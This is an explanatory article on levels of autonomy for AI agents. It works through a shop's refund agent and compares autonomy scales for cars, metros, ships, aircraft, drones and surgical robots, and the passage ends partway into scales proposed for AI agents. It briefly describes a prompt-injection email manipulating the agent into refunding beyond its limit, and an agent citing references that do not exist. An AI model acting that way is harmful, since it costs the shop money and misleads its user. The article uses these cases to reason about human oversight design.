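# Levels of autonomy for AI agents and how to decide how much independence an agent should have

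## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by using tools over several steps. An agent that books travel might search for flights, compare prices, fill in the form and pay. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. Some agents ask before every action, some work while a person watches, and some run overnight unsupervised. Researchers and public bodies have proposed scales of autonomy, often with four or five levels, that run from full human control to full independence. Some of these scales draw on the levels engineers use to classify self-driving cars.

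### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and observe that even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", describes what a customer gets, while Anthropic's describes how the software works, requiring a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that files expense claims could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Anthropic's.

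A more mechanical test comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They look for a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with one of its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A layer of software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into an action such as a database query and passes the result back as new input. A chatbot that answers a question in one pass has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Self-driving cars and chess engines do have one, but agents built on language models are more general. Reid and colleagues caution that verbs like "plan" describe a pattern of behaviour and do not imply understanding.

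The related phrase "agentic AI" usually means something larger than a single agent. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the phrase for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods.

The example used throughout is an online shop that gives an agent its customer-service inbox and the power to issue refunds. A customer writes that one of the four lamps in her order arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, works out what the shop owes her, instructs the payment system and writes back. Each step depends on the one before. For example, if the order record shows that the shop has already refunded the lamp, the agent should send a different reply. Companies already run similar agents. Reid and colleagues,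 who consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, describe tightly restricted agents that resolve customer queries by following a handbook and refuse to answer when they find no relevant source. Mistakes are more serious when an agent can also pay out money.

### Capability, authority, agency and autonomy

Capability is what an agent is able to do, and authority is what the people responsible for it permit it to do. Suppose the shop's policy permits refunds of up to $200, but the agent's login to the payment system accepts any sum. The agent then has the capability to refund $5,000 but not the authority. An agent can also have the authority to do something it does badly, as when the shop permits it to answer emails in Portuguese but its Portuguese is poor. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes much the same distinction between the competencies that make an agent effective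 and the authority that determines its permissions and its place among other agents.

If the shop only writes "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, it restricts the agent's authority but not its capability. The agent might still exceed the limit by mistake, or because a fraudulent email contains text that manipulates it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. A cap inside the payment system also removes the agent's capability to issue larger refunds.

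Agency is harder to define. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that philosophers commonly define it as the capacity to act intentionally, and many people doubt that software has intentions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) acknowledge this doubt and use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action. They define agency as the capacity to formulate an intention for an action and carry that action out. An AI agent's agency therefore depends heavily on its tools, since it can't carry out an action without the means to do so.

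Feng and colleagues use two imagined agents to distinguish agency from autonomy. The first can call a calculator but cannot browse the web, and it runs continuously in the background of a user's application, doing large volumes of calculations without supervision. It has little agency but a great deal of autonomy. The second has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore adjust agency and autonomy separately. In the shop, taking away the payment tool would lower the agent's agency, while requiring a clerk's approval for each refund would lower its autonomy. Either change guards against bad refunds, but removing the tool also prevents good ones, and requiring approval takes a clerk's time.

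Agency in this sense overlaps with capability, because an agent that loses a tool loses some of both. Unlike agency, capability also depends on skill. Two agents with the same inbox, order database and payment login can act on the same things, but the one with the better model will make more sense of a muddled complaint.

Autonomy is the easiest of the four to change because the harness can require a person's approval for any action, or stop requiring it, without changing the model or tools. This supports Feng and colleagues' central claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. But capability still limits autonomy, since an agent that gets stuck on every third email will often need its user's help, whatever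 its designers intended.

For the shop, Feng and colleagues' definition needs to refer to the involvement of the shop's staff, because the agent acts on the shop's authority and the shop answers for what it does. They define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI agent. Read literally, that makes the customer the user, since she wrote the email.

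Other writers use the words differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on whom people blame when AI causes harm, treats "agent" and "autonomy" as almost interchangeable because autonomy is the only component of agency that its scenarios vary. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) differs more sharply, counting an agent as autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. By that standard the refund agent is not autonomous even if it works alone all year, because the shop can revoke its mandate at any moment. That definition suits questions of ultimate responsibility, but it doesn't much help a shop manager, who will keep the power to switch the agent off in any case and has to decide how often a clerk should check on it.

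### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for how often a person checks a system are older than AI agents. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds them in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third position, on the loop, became familiar through the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that fire with no human input. The same three positions apply to an AI agent that issues refunds, which might need a person's approval for each one, work under a person who can override it, or act without human input.

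With a **human in the loop**, the agent cannot take an action until a person approves it. Suppose the agent misreads the complaint about the broken lamp and proposes a refund of $160, the price of all four lamps, when the shop owes $40 for one. A clerk who carefully checks the proposal against the email will notice the mistake and reject the refund before it is paid. If the clerk does nothing, the refund isn't paid either.

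With a **human on the loop**, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The agent issues the refund, which appears on the clerk's screen, and the payment stands unless she intervenes. If she notices in time, she can halt the agent and perhaps reverse the transfer. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Lassiter and Bent describe a refund agent that has to confirm the return of an item, restock it and pay the customer, and they point out that the order of the steps determines what goes wrong after an interruption. If the agent pays first and the clerk then stops it, the shop has paid without knowing whether the item came back.

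With a **human out of the loop**, the agent acts with nobody watching, and people see at most the results. The shop can still switch the agent off, but nobody can step in to stop a particular refund. The shop discovers the mistake when the accounts don't balance or a customer reports it.

The OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2021) adds a position below these, called human support, in which the system only recommends and a person decides whether to act. The scheme has four grades of "action autonomy", which it pairs with human support, human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. With human support, the shop's agent would write "a $40 refund appears due" and leave the clerk to decide whether to pay it.

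These labels are less precise than they look. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. The same reasoning applies to a clerk who sees refunds only after the bank has settled them. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, goes further and wants the Department of Defense to drop the vocabulary altogether because it sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. He also shows that the label depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, since she steers and switches the system on and off. If the process is only controlling speed and distance, she is on the loop.

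The same confusion can arise with the refund agent. The manager who wrote the returns policy and switched the agent on could claim to be in the loop of customer service, even though nobody sees individual refunds. DiNapoli's criticism is a good reason to label particular actions rather than the whole agent. The shop might keep a clerk in the loop for refunds above $100 and on the loop for smaller ones, and let the agent answer questions about delivery dates with no one watching. We would need evidence beyond the labels to know whether the clerk would stay attentive in any of these positions.

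### What independence saves and what it risks

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent handles 400 refund requests in an eight-hour day and makes the lamp mistake in one case out of 50, so it overpays eight customers a day by $120 each. If a clerk approves every refund at one minute each, she spends six hours and 40 minutes a day, and the agent saves the shop little more than typing. If she instead reads a log of completed refunds once an hour, at ten seconds each, she spends about 67 minutes a day, and an average of one bad refund goes out before each check. If nobody checks until the accounts close after 30 days, supervision takes no staff time, but the shop overpays 240 customers by a total of $28,800.

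The middle course comes out best only because a lamp is cheap and payments can sometimes be reversed. The result would be different if the agent were closing customers' accounts or deleting their records, because a single unreviewed error could then cost more than a year of the clerk's time.

Longer tasks increase both the benefits and the risks of autonomy. An agent that must wait for approval at every step can work no faster than the person who approves, and it stops when that person is away. An agent that doesn't wait can carry on through a task of hundreds of steps, but small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then a task of *n* steps succeeds without error with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the six steps of the lamp refund all succeed about 94% of the time, while all the steps of a 100-step task succeed about 37% of the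 time. The formula underestimates success for an agent that notices and repairs failed steps, which the loop of acting and observing makes possible. How often that happens depends on the work. Reid and colleagues explain that software suits agents well because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In long-range planning there is often nothing to check against, and early errors compound over every later step.

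Speed and copying make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents pass work to one another, a failure can spread faster than a person can intervene. They also note that many instances made from one specification share its flaws. Ten copies of the refund agent are therefore liable to misread the same emails, whereas ten human clerks would misread different ones.

Before the shop connects the agent to its payment system, it needs to describe the agent's autonomy precisely enough that a customer, an insurer or a regulator would understand it the same way. It also needs to decide how much autonomy the agent should have for the task. The same is true for anyone else who puts an agent to work.

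## What do the six levels of driving automation classify?

The best-known scale of machine independence covers driving automation. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries, publishes it as standard J3016, which has six levels numbered 0 to 5. SAE first issued the standard in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dates from September 2026 and rewords the short descriptions of Levels 1 to 5. For example, the 2021 edition described Level 2 as "partial driving automation", while the new edition describes it as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, which rest on a handful of technical terms that the 2021 edition sets out at length.

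### The driving task and its fallback

The levels concern a single activity, which SAE calls the dynamic driving task. It covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing where to go and when to leave, so someone who types an address into a driverless car performs no part of the driving task.

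SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, a weaker state. A driver who is monitoring the road detects and classifies what is around the car and prepares to respond, though she may still glance away to tune the radio. A receptive person will react to a signal but isn't watching for one, just as someone reading a book will react to a fire alarm.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in, such as a type of road, fair weather, certain hours or a defined area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

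The fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its domain. A person can either keep driving manually or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An automated system that performs the fallback has to reach that condition itself, perhaps on the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system may be able to do one without the other. For example, a feature that can drive through an entire traffic jam might be unable to get past a crash scene.

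### From Level 0 to Level 5

Four questions are enough to place a feature on the scale.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who performs the fallback? | Is the domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
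| 3 | System | System | A person on call, who becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

Level 0 is called "no driving automation", but it includes some automatic features. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which responds to the car in front, is Level 1, as is a feature that centres the car in its lane. Using these two features together is Level 2, according to SAE International's one-page chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

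At Level 3 the system also takes over watching the road. The chart's example is a "traffic jam chauffeur", which does all the driving in a jam while a person stays ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails in a Level 4 taxi, the car might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and summon help. SAE therefore classes everyone on board as a passenger, including anyone sitting behind the wheel. Level 5 removes the limit on the domain, except in conditions no human driver could manage, so a Level 5 car could reasonably stop for a severe blizzard.

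### Levels 2 and 3 from the driver's seat

A car running a Level 2 feature and a car running a Level 3 feature can look the same from outside. In a slow motorway queue, both may steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while the person behind the wheel keeps her hands in her lap. The position of her hands doesn't show which level is in use, because some Level 2 systems allow hands-free driving, as SAE Update (2022) noted, but still require the driver to monitor them.

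*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A person in a Level 2 car is still driving, and has to see a stalled truck and brake if the system fails to recognise it. A person in a Level 3 car can look away until the car issues what SAE calls a request to intervene.

A Level 2 driver is on the loop for steering and speed. Level 3 doesn't fit any of the three positions (in, on or out of the loop), because nobody has to supervise the driving but a particular person must take over when alerted.

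Being on call at Level 3 is harder than it sounds because the person must respond to an evident malfunction even if the system doesn't ask her to intervene. When the system does ask, SAE expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds. In one of SAE's examples, a front tyre blows out in stop-and-go traffic, and the person feels the car pull to one side and takes over. SAE does not expect her to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror. This division seems fair at walking pace, but at motorway speed somebody absorbed in a film could need longer to understand the situation than the blow-out allows. The 2026 edition keeps the duty to respond to malfunctions, describing Level 3 as needing a human to drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

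Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves in favourable conditions, such as when the shoulder beside them is empty. They are still Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere and in all conditions they are designed for.

### How a feature gets its level

A level describes a feature while it is running, and one car can have features at different levels. SAE describes a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, each at Level 1, and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. The owner drives to the motorway herself, must be ready to take over while the feature drives in a jam, and drives again when the traffic clears. Calling the car "Level 3" would misdescribe most of her journey.

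The maker decides a driving system's level. SAE notes that nobody can empirically derive the information needed to assign a level, because a level records the roles that the design and instructions assign to the system and the person, regardless of how they actually behave. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting her role but still has it. A maker can therefore keep a very capable system at Level 2 by telling drivers to supervise it. This is a clear precedent for Feng and colleagues' view that an AI agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability.

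A higher level does not mean a better or safer system. SAE calls its levels descriptive and says in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) treats Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4. A taxi of this kind might serve one city, doing all the driving within the boundary and, if a sensor fails, pulling over and stopping without any action from the passenger. Its driving feature is Level 4 because the system performs every role, but only in a limited domain.

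If a carmaker extended its motorway assistant to steer and control speed on every road in the country, with the driver watching throughout, the assistant would still be Level 2, because a person would have to do part of the driving task. It would cover far more road than the taxi, including country lanes where the taxi would be useless. SAE's table lists the domain of a Level 2 feature as limited, but SAE explains that the table's entries are minimum capabilities, so wider coverage would not change the level. A valet-parking feature that creeps through one car park with nobody on board is Level 4, although few people would say it drives better than the assistant.

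### Criticism within the driving field

The numbered levels are easy to mistake for a ranking, which SAE says they are not. Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, although SAE defines no level between 2 and 3. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, says manufacturers have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised Level 2 features and driverless Level 4 systems, and warns that drivers who overestimate their car's abilities stop paying attention. After an accident, carmakers have the opposite incentive, and City News Service reports that they often avoided blame by arguing that the feature was merely an assistant. Governments have begun to intervene, and TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that legislators there forced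 Tesla to rename its system.

In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued that the levels present progress as a transfer of driving from person to machine, which draws attention away from the places, infrastructure and people that any self-driving service depends on.

SAE distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives advice, from a remote driver, who takes control. If a Level 4 taxi stops in front of an object in its lane, an assistant can look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving, so the feature remains Level 4. If the design instead relies on a remote person to take over when the system asks, the feature is Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat. The level does not show how often a fleet calls for advice or how well its operator has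 trained the people who answer. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate, treats this work as a safety matter in its own right, and AVSC (2026) sets out a common baseline for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

Some in the industry prefer to classify systems by what the driver must physically do. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, proposed in 2023 to sort systems by whether the driver needs her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, with a separate category for vehicles that need no driver. A buyer can understand "hands off, eyes on" without reading a standard. The phrase also separates Level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving from those that do not, a distinction missing from the SAE levels. But a buyer cannot know from "eyes off" alone whether she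 must take over in an emergency, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

SAE International defends the levels by saying it meant them as vocabulary. In a 2017 presentation, it argued that designers, regulators and the people who train customers needed a common framework that makes the driver's role clear. The 2021 edition calls the levels a useful shorthand and offers "categories" as an alternative name. This answers the complaint that the levels fail to measure safety, since SAE never offered them for that purpose. It is a weaker reply to Stayton and Stilgoe, because most people see the numbers in advertisements and headlines, without the definitions. The 2026 rewording looks like a partial concession, because it replaces words that grade the machine, such as "partial", "conditional" and "high", with phrases about when a human must supervise or drive.

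### What carries over to software agents

The question about the domain also applies well to AI agents. The online shop could limit its refund agent to emails in English about orders from the past 90 days, with refunds of up to $200, while the order database is working. From Level 3 upwards, SAE makes it the system's job to recognise when it is about to exceed its limits. A refund agent could easily check an order date or a sum of money, but it would have more trouble with a customer who mentions, in the fourth paragraph of a complaint about a lamp, that the broken glass cut her hand. The request is now an injury claim, which a cap in the payment system would not detect, so the shop must rely on the model or a person to notice it.

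The question about fallback is at least as useful, since a label such as "human on the loop" doesn't specify who handles a failure or how. Suppose the payment system stops responding halfway through a refund. Under an arrangement like Level 3, a clerk has to finish the case, so the shop must decide who is on call, how quickly they should respond and what information they need. Under one like Level 4, the agent has to stop the case in an orderly way without help.

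"The entire task" is hard to define for agents. SAE can define it for cars because driving is much the same activity in every car and somebody else chooses the destination. Agents have no such common task. The same agent might issue refunds and compare suppliers, choosing its own intermediate goals in each case, and its level for refunds would not indicate its level for comparing suppliers. The shop could define the refund task as tightly as SAE defines driving, and the levels would then fit that one workflow reasonably well. They would be a much worse fit for an agent sold to do whatever its user asks.

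The minimal risk condition is even harder to apply to software agents. A car parked on the shoulder is usually safer than a faulty one moving in traffic, so stopping is a good default for cars, but it may not be for agents. An agent that halts while moving customer records to a new database could leave neither copy usable, and jobs it has already scheduled might keep running after it stops. Designers have to work out the safe stopping points for each task. In the refund case, the agent can stop safely before any money moves or after the shop has both paid the customer and confirmed the return.

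SAE also allows Level 4 and 5 features to delay disengaging when a passenger requests it, whereas features at lower levels must hand over at once. The shop might accept a similar delay from an agent that needs a few seconds to complete a payment, as long as the shop, not the agent, sets the maximum.

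## How do railways, ships, aircraft, drones and surgical robots grade autonomy?

SAE's levels describe how a person and a machine divide the task of driving. Railways, shipping, aviation, military robotics and surgery needed scales for other kinds of work, and each field's scale grades something different. Some metro lines routinely run at the top level of the rail scale, but the top level of the surgical scale is still hypothetical.

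### Railways

Railways use grades of automation (GoA), numbered 0 to 4. According to *Automated metros*, a guide from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), a line's grade depends on how the basic functions of running a train are divided between staff and the system. At GoA 0, a driver operates the train on sight, like a tram driver in street traffic.

Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine*, a trade-press guide, describes the other grades. At GoA 1 the driver still drives, but a protection system brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a red signal. At GoA 2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and starts each departure. At GoA 3 the cab is empty and an attendant rides on board to deal with emergencies. At GoA 4 the train needs no staff on board, and people in a control centre often manage it remotely.

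The grades do not show whether the person or the machine can override the other. Even at GoA 1, where a person does all the driving, the protection system brakes the train if it passes a red signal, whether or not the driver wants to stop.

GoA 4 has been in daily service for over 40 years. UITP dates metro automation from 1981, and Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles* names Lille, which opened its line in 1983, as the first driverless metro. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA 4 line, up from 13 in 2000, and the lines covered 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a company that runs such lines, gives a current total above 2,300 km and repeats a forecast that it will double by 2030.

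Metros reached this level of automation largely because their track is closed. UITP counts a system as a metro only if it runs on an exclusive right-of-way, so trains don't share their route with cyclists or vans. Platform screen doors, which RATP Dev recommends for busy lines, also keep passengers off the track. Paris and Nuremberg converted existing lines to driverless operation in the 2010s, but the track on those lines was already closed when trains had drivers.

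Progress has been much slower on open track. *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026), a presentation from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, lists GoA 4 as a target for 2030, including for trams. Europe's Rail also aims to have technology by 2030 that would allow driverless trains on main lines.

GoA 4 means only that no staff have to be on the train, so a GoA 4 line can still employ many people. RATP Dev describes jobs moving to maintenance, control centres and passenger assistance, and finds that visible staff can reassure passengers, especially when a line is new.

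### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with four degrees of autonomy, listed in its *Autonomous shipping*. At degree one, the ship has automated processes and decision support, and a crew on board is in control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, people still control the ship remotely, but nobody is on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

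These degrees combine whether a crew is on board with whether people or software make the decisions. Moving from degree two to degree three removes the crew but leaves a person ashore in control, while moving to degree four hands the decisions to software. Degree four doesn't specify whether anyone is on board, so it would cover both an empty ship and one carrying ten engineers.

IMO used the degrees to review which of its rules autonomous ships would disrupt. The review found that even words such as "master" and "crew" needed clarifying, particularly for degrees three and four. IMO then wrote a new code, which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, applies only to cargo ships and is voluntary (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.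 The ship classification society DNV calls 2032 the earliest date and reports that the committee may need to revisit it (*IMO MSC 111*, 2026).

The adopted text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), drops the four degrees. Applicants for a ship's approval instead describe its "modes of operation", stating which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and whether they are on board or ashore. The mode can change during a voyage. A cargo ship might navigate by itself in open water and switch to a remote operator's control near the coast.

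In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the industry body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) welcomes the change. She argues that degrees make autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is, because one function on a ship can be autonomous while another is operated remotely and a third still needs people on board.

The Code limits autonomy at two scales. Each autonomous or remote system has an operational design domain, like a driving feature, and the whole ship has an "operational envelope" that covers its area, traffic, weather and connectivity. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can continue safely within its envelope, IMO calls this a degraded state. This might happen when a camera fails but the radar still works. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed for risk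 in advance. A ship may need several fallback states, since stopping could be safe in open sea but dangerous in a busy strait.

IMO also keeps a person responsible in every mode. Each ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions. The number of ships per operator also matters, so if a remote centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind its approval.

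NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* identifies a dilemma in this approach. If software really runs the ship, people will not be at the core of its operation, though IMO says they will be. But if people remain closely involved, the ship might not count as autonomous under the Code. The Code works better for the many arrangements between these extremes, which are also likely to enter service first. IMO still describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, although trials are increasing.

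Some delegations thought the Code paid too little attention to the people involved. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for seafarers. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction to the trial phase that follows adoption. This seems to leave a significant gap, because the Code relies on people being able to take over from automation.

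### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out three levels, each divided in two.

At Level 1, the AI assists a person. A Level 1A system helps a pilot or air traffic controller gather and interpret information, perhaps by highlighting nearby aircraft on a display. A Level 1B system helps them decide what to do, for instance by suggesting a change of route, which they can accept or ignore.

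At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the AI can now carry out actions. At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the AI works on tasks allocated to it in advance, and the person directs it and keeps full authority. At Level 2B, collaboration, the person has only partial authority, and the two work towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what as the situation changes.

EASA's Level 3 is advanced automation. A Level 3A system decides and acts by itself, but a person can override it. Nobody can override a Level 3B system. EASA's example is a system that protects safety when human oversight is lost, such as when a pilot falls unconscious. IMO's Code has no equivalent to Level 3B because a ship's master must always be able to intervene.

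EASA's 2024 guidance gives developers detailed objectives for Levels 1 and 2 only. Some conventional automation already does work that resembles Level 3. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first approved in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, does not rely on machine learning but can choose an airport and land there if the pilot is incapacitated. It takes over only in an emergency, to make one safe landing, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off.

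### Drones and other unmanned vehicles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the 2000s that covers drones, ground robots and unmanned vessels. It scores a machine on three axes. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the decisions they involve. Environmental complexity covers terrain, obstacles and how quickly the surroundings change. Human independence is higher when the operator has to intervene less often and for less time.

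NIST rates human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity on separate axes, and two imaginary drones illustrate why. One photographs a flat field every morning along a fixed grid, and its owner only looks at the pictures. The other searches a collapsed building for survivors, and its operator steps in every few minutes when it gets lost. The farm drone scores higher on human independence, but the rescue drone scores far higher on the other two. A scale that recorded only how often a person intervened would rank the farm drone first and hide how much easier its job is.

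A machine at the top ALFUS level would complete the most complex missions in extreme environments with almost no human involvement. This describes an ideal more than any drone in service. ALFUS has no register of machines' scores, so it cannot show how many have reached a given level. It also takes more work to apply than the other scales, because an assessor has to choose and score measures on each axis before reaching a result.

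### Surgical robots

Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for surgery, numbered 0 to 5:

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the surgeon's movements.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The surgeon stays in continuous control while the robot guides or steadies the work, for example by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden area.
- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out.
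- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot generates strategies for a task, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs an entire operation without a human.

The levels for surgical robots depend mainly on the share of decisions the robot makes. A Level 2 robot may move more precisely than any surgeon, but the surgeon has decided what it should do. At Level 3, the robot helps decide how to do it.

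A later review, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee et al., 2024), graded the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a similar scale that starts at Level 1. It screened nearly 38,000 records and identified 49 surgical robots. Of these, 86% were at Level 1 and three (6%) were at Level 3, the highest level any had reached.

Laboratory systems are more autonomous. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon controlling it. But the organs had been removed from the animals, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing movements, which account for much of the difficulty of live surgery.

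In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) drew on the autonomy levels for surgical robots and for driving to define three levels for medical AI agents: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. Even at the highest level, the agent can escalate exceptional cases to a person, and they judge that no current system fully achieves that level.

### What the scales grade, and where high autonomy works

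| Scheme | Levels | What it grades | Does it grade the environment? | Highest autonomy in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail grades | 0 to 4 | Functions left to staff | No | GoA 4 routine on metros: 2,279 km at the end of 2023 |
| IMO degrees, absent from the 2026 Code | 1 to 4 | Distance of the crew, then who decides | No | A limited number of crewless ships |
| EASA AI levels | 1 to 3, each in two parts | Authority the person keeps | No | Detailed guidance in 2024 for Levels 1 and 2 only |
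| ALFUS | 0 to 10 | Mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and human independence | Yes | No count available |
| Surgical levels | 0 to 5 | The robot's share of decisions | No | Level 3, for 6% of robots cleared in the US from 2015 to 2023 |

"Full autonomy" therefore means different things in different industries. A GoA 4 metro has no staff on board but is backed by a control centre, whereas a Level 5 surgical robot would have no human surgeon at all. Comparing "Level 3" systems in aviation and surgery would be even more misleading, since the surgical robot needs a surgeon to approve its plan, while the aviation system might not allow a person to override it.

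Rail offers the clearest evidence that a restricted environment makes automation easier, because metros and trams belong to the same industry and are graded on the same scale. Metros reached GoA 4 on closed track decades ago, while automating trams in street traffic is still a research goal. The environment is probably not the only reason, since a busy metro line also gains more from frequent trains and can better justify the cost of automation.

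How much autonomy is practical depends on how much variety remains in the environment after designers have restricted everything they can. An operating theatre keeps out strangers and bad weather as effectively as a metro tunnel does, but the difficult part of a surgical robot's environment is inside the patient and differs from one patient to the next.

For the online shop's refund agent, a form where customers select an order, an item and one of five reasons would be like a closed track, while an inbox that accepts any email is closer to street traffic.

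## Which autonomy scales have been proposed for AI agents?

Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed at least ten autonomy scales for AI systems, most with five or six levels. Like the scales for trains, ships and surgical robots, they grade different things. Some describe what the user does, while others describe what the AI does, who controls the program, or what an organisation permits. An agent can therefore be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

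### The user's role

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At every level, the agent can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user also makes the same request each time, asking the agent to help her understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

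At Level 1 the user is the operator. She plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she presses a button and offers code when she starts to analyse a dataset. It acts only when she calls on it or accepts a suggestion. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who are learning a skill.

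At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which she edits directly. She might give it the reading and keep the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document, where she can see the agent's progress. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides whether to skip the article. She can take over its work at any moment, for example if it starts citing references that don't exist.

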